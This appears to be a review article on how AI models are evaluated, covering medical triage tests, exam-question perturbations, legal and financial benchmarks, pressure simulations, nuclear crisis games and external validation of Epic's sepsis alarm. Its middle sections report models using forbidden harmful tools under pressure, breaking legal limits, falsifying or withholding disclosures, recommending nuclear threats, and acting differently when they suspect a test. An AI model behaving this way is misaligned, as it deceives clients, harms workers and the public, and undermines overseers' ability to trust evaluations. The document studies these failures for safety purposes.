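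ChatGPT Health also responded inconsistently to a patient with suicidal thoughts. It showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants of the case that gave only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also mentioned normal test results, even though normal blood tests don't make such a patient any safer.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design didn't reflect how people typically talk to ChatGPT about their health and gave a misleading picture of its performance. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that real users would leave out details, so ChatGPT was unlikely to perform better in actual use.

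### The same cases in four formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this dispute by giving the same 60 vignettes to six other models while varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The original prompt had required the model to answer with a letter, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. The six models were GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A physician checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the facts and urgency of the originals, and two language models converted free-text answers into one of the four levels.

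| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but under-triage of emergencies varied threefold. With the original prompt, the under-triage rate was far below 52%, and all of it came from the asthma case described by symptoms alone. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, so the right comparison is the rate for those same variants in the original data, rather than 52%. On those variants, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one emergency in four.

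Letting the models answer in their own words made the emergency figures worse, partly because of how the scale works. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage fell into the "24 to 48 hours" level. Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high, but the scale has no level for that advice. About 60% of all the free-text answers made the recommendation depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

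Format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked each model for an answer 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care, the correct answer, 4 times when it had to give a letter and 25 times in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it when giving a letter but did so all 25 times in free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors, but the researchers have since withdrawn that general claim.

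The format of a test therefore affects its result, and a triage score measures how a model performs in a particular format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't say how much of the difference comes from changed advice and how much from changed scoring, because the models wrote a new answer in each format. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region.

Their reply undermines 52% as an estimate of how often AI tools miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health's advice was sound. In 15 of 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma case, ChatGPT Health told the patient to wait for a doctor's visit. The six other models recommended the same level of care in 8 of 12 responses to the original prompt. It is less certain that this advice was a mistake, because the physician who audited the free-text answers didn't think the emergency department was the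 only defensible recommendation for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

A buyer can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing the format that staff will see. If the software fills in an urgency level on a nurse's screen, a test that makes the model answer with a single letter is realistic. If it gives advice in conversation, the test needs to let it ask questions, which none of the four formats did. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies so that every model gets the same information when it asks.

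### Altered exam questions

Researchers have also changed the questions, mostly using MedQA, a set of questions styled after medical licensing exams. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and kept 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer. All six models did worse. Accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1, from 96% to 79% for o3-mini, and from 81% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B.

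Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models partly recognise familiar answer patterns instead of reasoning about the patient. That is plausible, but the altered questions are probably also harder, because choosing "none of the other answers" means rejecting every alternative. In an ordinary exam, a candidate can pick the best option without being sure of it. Doctors' scores on the same altered questions would help to separate the two explanations.

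Guessing complicates such comparisons too. *CLEAR* (2026) varied the number of wrong options, and accuracy dropped with each one added. Qwen 3 4B, a small model, scored 75.4% on MedQA with one wrong option and 56.3% with four. But a random guess is right half the time with one wrong option and a fifth of the time with four. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knows about 51% of the answers in the easier version and 45% in the harder one, so most of the 19-point drop could come from random guesses being right less often.

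Removing the answer options prevents a model from guessing among them or eliminating wrong ones. In *Green Shielding* (2026), this reduced accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA but by only 3.9% on MedXpertQA, another medical test. Adding a sentence that conveyed urgency and anxiety had a smaller effect than changes in format.

Tests that search for failures produce the most striking figures. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) first made a mild change, telling 16 models that more than one option could be correct. Median accuracy on MedQA fell from 86% to 80%, though o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90%. They then took questions that each model had answered correctly and used software to alter them over up to five rounds, adapting the changes to the model's replies. These changes overturned 94% of the correct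 answers.

The 94% figure doesn't measure how often a doctor using these models would get wrong answers, because repeated attempts raise the chance of finding a failure. If each alteration had a 40% chance of changing the answer and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would change it 92% of the time. Pan and colleagues also started only from correct answers, so random variation could only make the models look worse. Their search shows that failures are easy to find, which matters most when an opponent is looking for them. The milder changes are a better guide to ordinary use. These results mostly concern models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop in the models of late 2026 is still unknown.

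### Realistic tasks in finance and law

Professional advice, unlike an exam question, usually has no short agreed answer. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks based on questions they or their clients would ask. Each task came with 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer, weighted from −10 for a severe error to +10 for something essential. A language model, o4-mini, marks each answer against the criteria, and the weighted result becomes a score between 0 and 1. In a check on 101 tasks, o4-mini agreed with experts about as often as two experts agreed with each other.

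In November 2025, the best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, and on the harder half of the tasks they were 0.39 and 0.37. By December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 had reached 61.2 out of 100, the top score on the law leaderboard kept by Scale AI, which built the test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.8.

Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.0, though at a lower reasoning setting than Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1. GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored higher than both, at 49.9. The newest models may give worse legal advice, or they may leave out points that the criteria reward. The marking may also be at fault, since the marker, o4-mini, is an older model and the check against experts used answers from 2025 or earlier. A law firm choosing a model would have to read some of the answers to find out.

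An answer can lose points just for omitting useful but inessential details, so a score of 61 doesn't mean that 39% of the advice is wrong. The leaderboard's margins of error, mostly about a point or less, apply to an average over hundreds of tasks, which can stay stable even when the advice to an individual client changes from one run to the next.

### More runs don't replace more cases

Changing one thing at a time in a test helps to identify causes. If a system reverses its advice when only the phrasing changes, the tester has found a fault that could affect real users, even if the test doesn't show how often. Stable answers are weaker evidence that a system is reliable, because the test covers only the changes the tester thought to make, and a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

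Repeating a test also adds little information about cases outside it. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 vignettes, 28 of them emergencies, in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. The chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, under-triaged the case in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. It would have been roughly 4% to 8% if the responses had been independent, but the same cases and chatbots recur.

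The chatbots' results differ from those for ChatGPT Health in direction as well as size, since 97% of the chatbots' errors were too cautious. This is another reason not to apply an error rate from one set of cases to another. Users could not have spotted the 23 missed emergencies from the chatbots' stated confidence, which was "high" for every one.

Averages can also hide changes between versions. The newer of two Gemini Pro models was 25 points more accurate overall than the older one, but its detection of emergencies fell by 3.6 points. The test included 28 emergencies, so the drop amounts to one case, which is too few to tell whether the update made the model more dangerous. A hospital could learn more by keeping a large set of its own difficult cases and running each several times, in the format its staff use, before accepting an update. Reversals on serious cases would be a good reason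 to delay the update. Finding none would justify tests with staff and patients, which cost more but can show whether the advice leads to better decisions.

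## Simulations that put the model itself under pressure

Unlike rewording a question, adding a deadline or an order from a superior may reasonably change some of a model's answers, but it shouldn't lead the model to break a rule in its instructions. To see whether it does, researchers give a model the same simulated task with and without a deadline, a shortage, a threat, an order or an incentive, and count how often it breaks the rule or makes a worse choice. If the two versions are otherwise identical, the difference between the two rates is the effect of the pressure. The method goes back to 2023, when Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested a model in a simulation of insider trading.

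In some of these simulations the model only makes recommendations, so they are direct evidence about decision support. In others it acts alone, for example by placing a trade or setting a wage. Those results matter more to a bank that lets an agent trade within limits than to a doctor who reads advice and can reject it.

### A forbidden tool that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents in simulated workplaces, on jobs involving cybersecurity, dangerous biology, dangerous chemistry or AI systems that copy themselves. Each agent had a safe tool and a harmful one, and its instructions forbade the harmful one by name and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so the agent had to either break the rule or leave the job unfinished.

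In the baseline runs, the agent received only the task. In the pressured runs, it then received up to 12 increasingly intense messages about pressures such as a deadline, financial losses or its own replacement. A run ended as soon as the agent used the harmful tool. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the agent used that tool, for six of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | No pressure | Up to maximum pressure | The same, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
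|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% probably overstates the effect of pressure, because an agent has 13 rounds in which it could use the harmful tool in a pressured run and only one in a baseline run. If an agent had a 4.7% chance of using the tool in each round, regardless of the messages it received, it would use the tool at least once over 13 independent rounds in 1 − 0.953¹³ = 46.5% of scenarios. GPT-4o's rate rose from 4.7% to 46.1%, so the extra rounds alone could account for its whole increase.

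They can't account for Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which the same calculation gives 39%, half the observed rate. For o3 it gives 25%, more than double the observed rate, so the rounds aren't independent and the calculation is only a rough guide. Sehwag and colleagues point out that many violations came immediately after a pressure message, including over 90% of GPT-4o's. But a neutral reminder to finish the job might have had the same effect. Runs with 12 neutral reminders would distinguish between the two explanations.

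The effect of the tool's name is easier to interpret because both versions had the same number of rounds. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name, with its function and the warnings unchanged, raised the average from 46.9% to 64.2%. Yet when asked directly whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios. A hospital or bank that quizzed a model on its rules would therefore learn little about whether it follows them. Picking the model with the best general ranking would not be safer either, because ranking and rule-breaking were almost unrelated across the 12 models (correlation about 0.10).

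Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, tested agents on more ordinary tasks, including travel planning, web browsing and a medical scenario. They created pressure by making the request conflict with a rule. In one case, the rules ban air travel, but the traveller urgently needs to be in Tokyo by 9 am and the fastest train arrives five hours too late. Some tasks were impossible to complete within the rules, so the right response was to say so.

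GPT-4o followed 71.1% of the applicable rules under low pressure and 54.5% under high pressure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 69.2% to 46.8%. Jiang and Tang explain that agents break rules to get results, which fits GPT-4o, whose success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. It doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two Qwen3 models, which followed fewer rules under high pressure and also succeeded less often.

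Jiang and Tang also conclude that better reasoning speeds up the decline, because stronger models write more elaborate justifications for breaking a rule. The figures support this only weakly. GPT-4o's rule-keeping fell by 23% from its initial level, about the same proportion as the small Qwen3-8B's (24%), and GPT-4o still kept more rules under high pressure than Qwen3-8B did under low pressure. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan first made its drop slightly larger (18.0 points instead of 16.6), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

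One of their remedies looks more promising. Keeping the urgent messages from the part of the system that makes the plan shrank Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 22.4 to 12.5 points, though GPT-4o's only shrank from 16.6 to 14.6. A hospital could try something similar with an AI adviser, for instance by passing on the patient's findings without the hurried clinician's remarks. It would have to keep any real information about how urgent the case is.

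### Targets that no lawful action can meet

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) built EconSafeBench, a test with 828 cases in which a model manages a portfolio, quotes market prices, advises clients, sets wages or runs an online platform. The researchers took the main limits from real laws and regulations, such as European rules on how concentrated a fund may be. Each type of decision comes in three versions: the model has only a performance target, the user asks it to violate the limit, or someone else, such as a manager or client, pushes for the violation.

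Overall, the share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. GPT-5.4's share was 10.7%. These rates exclude cases in which the model took no action, so they are not the share of all cases in which it broke a rule.

A return target was sometimes more dangerous than a blunt request to break the rules. When a user asked models acting as portfolio managers to exceed the limit on a position, all eight refused every time. When the models were given only a return target, two of the eight exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their actions. A compliance officer who tested only whether the models refuse improper requests would have passed all eight.

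Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier periods. The performance target rose after every ten periods but stayed the same in a matched control run. No model broke the portfolio limit in the first ten periods. On average, 87.5% of actions broke it in the next ten and 84.0% in the last ten. The control runs had no violations. This is much better evidence that pressure causes violations than PropensityBench offers, because both runs gave the agent the same number of chances to break the limit.

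In the wage task, the final target was a wage of 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never paid less than the minimum. The other five models did so in 47% to 100% of their final-phase decisions. GPT-5.4 had broken the portfolio limit in every action once the target rose, so its wage results would have been a poor predictor of how it managed a portfolio.

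In both tasks, violations appeared only once no lawful action could meet the target. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to impossible targets, but provides less evidence about targets that are merely demanding. A firm can apply this finding by checking, before it deploys an agent, whether the target is achievable within the rules. Watching for a gradual rise in violations would not have helped, since seven of the eight models went from no violations to a rate of at least 90% in a single step.

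In the long runs, agents acted alone, and a person who had to approve each trade could have stopped the violations. EconSafeBench's deception cases are more relevant to advisers, because a client can reject a risky recommendation but can't easily notice a fee that the adviser never mentioned. In these cases, models falsified information, left out required disclosures or understated bad news in 7.0% to 28.1% of actions.

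### Passing the decision upward

Breaking a rule isn't always wrong. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains 200 business dilemmas in hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. In one, a major customer will leave unless the company builds a feature that its policy forbids. The model must choose whether to follow the policy, make an exception or refer the decision to a superior. Each dilemma also comes in five versions with added pressure, such as an executive's private instruction or a bonus for the employee who decides.

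Seven people with work experience judged every version. Without added pressure, they followed the policy 71.8% of the time and made an exception 10.9% of the time. Under pressure, they followed it 42% to 52% of the time. They made an exception 33.4% of the time when a superior or colleague encouraged it, and 20.1% of the time when they would benefit personally.

GPT-5 responded to pressure mainly by referring the decision to a superior. It did so in 54% to 72% of the pressured dilemmas, compared with 31.3% of the basic ones. When the pressure was a personal bonus, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss almost never made an exception (0.6% to 4.0%). Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen-3 were less cautious, making exceptions in 68% to 76% of the basic dilemmas, even without added pressure.

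These questions have no agreed correct answers. The respondents disagreed with each other nearly as much as chance would predict, so a model that differs from them isn't necessarily wrong. They were also ordinary workers answering hypothetical questions in Japanese, and specialists with their own jobs at stake might choose differently.

GAIN is closer to decision support than the agent tests are, because the model gives one answer with its reasons and the test ends there. Referring the decision to a superior is probably right for many of the dilemmas, but it gives the superior more work. Out of 1,000 decisions, GPT-5 would refer about 313 in normal conditions and up to 720 under pressure. In a crisis that affects the whole organisation, the superior could therefore get more than twice as many decisions when there is least time to consider them. Referral also doesn't help if the person consulting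 the model is already the most senior one available.

### Why the results disagree

Models turned down the tempting option in GAIN but took it in EconSafeBench, partly because the incentives differed. GAIN offers a bonus to the employee whose role the model plays, and developers probably train models to refuse such self-serving choices. In EconSafeBench, the forbidden action is the only way to do the assigned job well. GAIN also lists referral as one of three equally simple answers, whereas an agent in the other tests has to stop working on its task to make one.

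Even the ranking of models changes between benchmarks. In PropensityBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the harmful tool in 68.0% of pressured scenarios and o3-mini in 33.2%. In EconSafeBench's 30-period portfolio runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best record of all eight models, with 21.7% of actions over the limit, while o3-mini had 64.5%. Resistance to pressure doesn't seem to be a general property that a buyer can look up. A bank would have to test models under its own rules and targets, and give them a way to decline or refer the decision.

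### Prompts that tell a medical model to hurry

Hospitals that install a language model usually write standing instructions for it, and some of these could accidentally put it under pressure. *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) varied two features of such instructions independently. The prompt described either a busy emergency clinician or one with plenty of time, and told the model to prioritize either safety or efficiency. GPT-5.2 Pro assessed 28 invented emergency patients twice under each of the four combinations, for a total of 224 runs.

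Four of the patients were traps, where a step that looks efficient is dangerous unless the doctor first rules something out. For example, a patient with chest pain may seem to need a drug against blood clots, but the drug can be fatal if the pain comes from a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery.

| Instructions | Average number of tests proposed | Right diagnosis ranked first | Unsafe plans in trap cases |
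|---|---|---|---|
| Time available, safety first | 4.32 | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Short of time, safety first | 3.38 | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Time available, efficiency first | 3.00 | 92.9% | 0 of 8 |
| Short of time, efficiency first | 1.95 | 89.3% | 8 of 8 |

The instructions "be efficient" and "you are busy" each reduced the number of tests, but only the two together produced unsafe plans. A hospital that tried each instruction separately could have concluded that both were harmless. Measuring diagnostic accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because the right diagnosis was among the model's top five in all 224 runs.

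The difference between eight unsafe plans in eight runs and none is too large to be chance, but it comes from only four patients. Zero unsafe plans in eight runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, so the other three prompts aren't proven safe. Harada tested only one model on one day. The instruction to be efficient also encouraged the model to consider sending patients home, which goes beyond asking for speed.

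This experiment is directly relevant to AI advisers because the model wrote plans for a clinician to read. It also suggests a simple precaution, which is to tell the model to put safety first. That instruction prevented the unsafe plans even when the prompt described a busy department, and it made the advice for patients going home more specific, with clearer warning signs and times for returning. A real shortage of time is a different problem because it affects the clinician who has to notice the mistake.

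### Nuclear crises

Militaries already use AI to help find targets, and staff who prepare options for political leaders may consult language models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision through the options it suggests, so researchers have tested models in simulated nuclear crises.

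In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude Sonnet 4 reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time.

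GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when it faced a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in one of six attempts and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that level in all eight attempts and won 75% of its games. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that appears restrained in one time frame may be dangerous in another, so safety tests need to include both.

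That recommendation is sensible, but the games can't show how much of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior the deadlines caused, because the scenarios also differed in their stories and stakes. Payne acknowledges this, but argues that the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time the likelier explanation. Playing each scenario with and without a deadline would test that.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend a course of action, as an adviser would, whereas Payne's models acted alone as heads of state. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that receives the advice and adding sentences about the stakes. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, which produced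 about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats. No model recommended using the weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

This looks far more restrained than Payne's games, but part of the difference comes from how games were counted. Payne counted a game if a model reached the nuclear level on any turn, and that level included threats of strategic strikes. Even with a 2% chance per turn, a model would reach that level in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the difference may come from Payne's models playing a game with a winner, against an opponent who strikes back.

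Pressure had a modest effect on the recommendations. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option, nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The country being advised mattered more than the added pressure. Averaged over all models, nuclear recommendations made up 31% of the advice for North Korea and 10% of the advice for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

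Inconsistency is the more serious problem for an adviser. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed in only 43% of cases overall, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation and have no sign that the next run might contradict it.

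The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so the disagreement reflects both. Users would often face similar randomness, and advice about nuclear threats isn't much use if it depends on the order of a list. Asking several times and showing the officer the spread of answers would reveal the disagreement, but not which answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

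Jensen and colleagues didn't put their scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether 8% or 23% is too high. In an earlier study, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. Those models are several generations old, and the crisis had no nuclear options.

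Multiple-choice prompts may make some recommendations look starker than they would be in practice. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics, the alternatives the models proposed were mostly combinations of the listed options or versions with conditions attached, which a real adviser could suggest from the start.

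### Does the model treat it as a game or a test?

Models may behave differently in a simulation because the text they receive looks like one, which could distort the results in either direction. A model may be more aggressive than it would be when advising a real government if it treats the crisis as a game to win, or more careful if it recognises a safety test.

The first suspicion may apply to Payne's games, because they have winners and the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. That description may explain some of the erratic play. The suspicion applies less to the recommendations that Jensen and colleagues collected, because there was no opponent to beat.

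*SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled a simulated robot. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange tasks and 6% of continuous-control tasks. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

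If the suspicion caused the caution, tests understate the danger, though not necessarily by much. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test in one episode out of five, its measured rate would be 36% instead of 39%. But suspicion may not be the cause, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, then decided that it was probably expected to do the task, and did it.

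Asking models whether a scenario is real doesn't settle whether they suspect a test when no one asks. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) studied agents instructed to cover up crimes, then added a request to say whether the situation was real. GPT-5.2 answered that it was a test in seven of ten runs and was unsure in the other three. But the transcripts showed models treating the request itself as a clue, so the researchers drew no conclusion about the runs without it.

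Sehwag and colleagues defend their method as a stress test, not a trick to get round a model's safeguards, because deadlines and shortages are common in real work and their messages don't adapt to what the model does. This answers the objection that they manipulated the models, but not the objection that the models could tell the situation was artificial. Jiang and Tang argue that real stakes would produce worse behaviour than the purely verbal ones they used, so their results are a lower bound on bad behaviour. They may be right, but they have no evidence from real use, and a model might equally be more careful when real money or patients are involved.

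A better defence is to compare pressured and unpressured versions of the same scenario, as EconSafeBench's matched runs and Harada's four prompts allow. If a model suspects a test in both versions, the suspicion affects both rates, and the difference between them still shows that the pressure changed its behaviour. The comparison fails if the pressure itself makes the model suspect a test, as a message threatening almost total ruin within the hour might. Ordinary pressure, such as a higher sales target or an instruction to be brief, is less likely to do so, which makes the experiment more convincing.

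The objection applies most to the absolute rates. The results don't imply that a portfolio agent in a real bank would break its limits 87.5% of the time, or that a model advising a government would recommend nuclear threats in exactly 8% of crises. None of these pressure experiments covers the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5 models. *SayDo* did include Claude Fable 5.2 and found no sign in its reasoning summaries that it suspected a test, but a summary can omit such a suspicion.

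## Re-testing models on new patients, later markets and worse conditions

External validation runs a model on real data from places or times that its developer didn't use, rather than on simulated cases, and compares its predictions with what happened. This measures the effect of distribution shift directly, often without collecting new data, since hospital records and market prices already exist.

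A developer's own figures tend to be higher, even without dishonesty. Developers usually keep whichever version scored best on their own data, and part of that score is luck. They also choose what counts as a correct prediction and how early it has to come, so a buyer with stricter needs will get worse results from the same software.

### A sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and delayed treatment leads to more deaths. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

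In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 hospitalisations. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The researchers found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

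Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% at an alert threshold of 6, which is within the company's recommended range. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 patients developed sepsis. The model raised alerts for 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis, and missed the other 44 cases. Staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation reports that they would need to evaluate 109 patients per case if they checked again every time the score was high, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

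Many of the correct alerts also flagged sepsis that doctors already knew about. Only 183 of the 6,971 patients who triggered alerts, or about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected to the choice of threshold. The company said that a threshold of 6 suited a team that wants to flag many possible cases, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one to reduce false alarms. But raising the threshold can't reduce the number of missed cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That could be a benefit, but whether it is worth 38 alerts for every such patient identified depends on how much work each alert causes.

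### Which predictions count

Much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 came from differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by scoring the same model in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations.

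| Predictions counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Some of this drop probably reflects how little the record contains early in a stay, rather than the model's reliance on doctors' orders. But an early warning has to work from that limited record, or it will arrive after the doctor already suspects the problem.

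COVID-19 then changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had 35% fewer patients, partly because they had cancelled planned operations, but the number of alerts still rose by 43%. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have correctly reflected how ill the patients were, but they still added to the nurses' workload at an especially bad time.

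### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. This time the AUCs were close to or better than those from Epic's own tests, which had ranged from 0.83 to 0.86.

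The results still varied too much for one hospital to rely on another's. To catch 60% of cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss far more patients than it expected. A hospital with a higher AUC could also have less reliable alarms. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, but 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

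The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some septic patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic before then. They made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

Because staff saw the alerts during this test, they may have influenced the results. A nurse who responds to an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided this problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) by running a locally trained copy of the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals, without showing staff its alerts. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending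 on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

Even the middle figure, an AUC of 0.89, overstates the model's performance. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and most of them were easy to tell apart from septic patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. One earlier fault seems to be fixed, since leaving out predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics didn't lower the overall AUC. But leaving out predictions made after an order for lactate, a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis, lowered it to 0.75.

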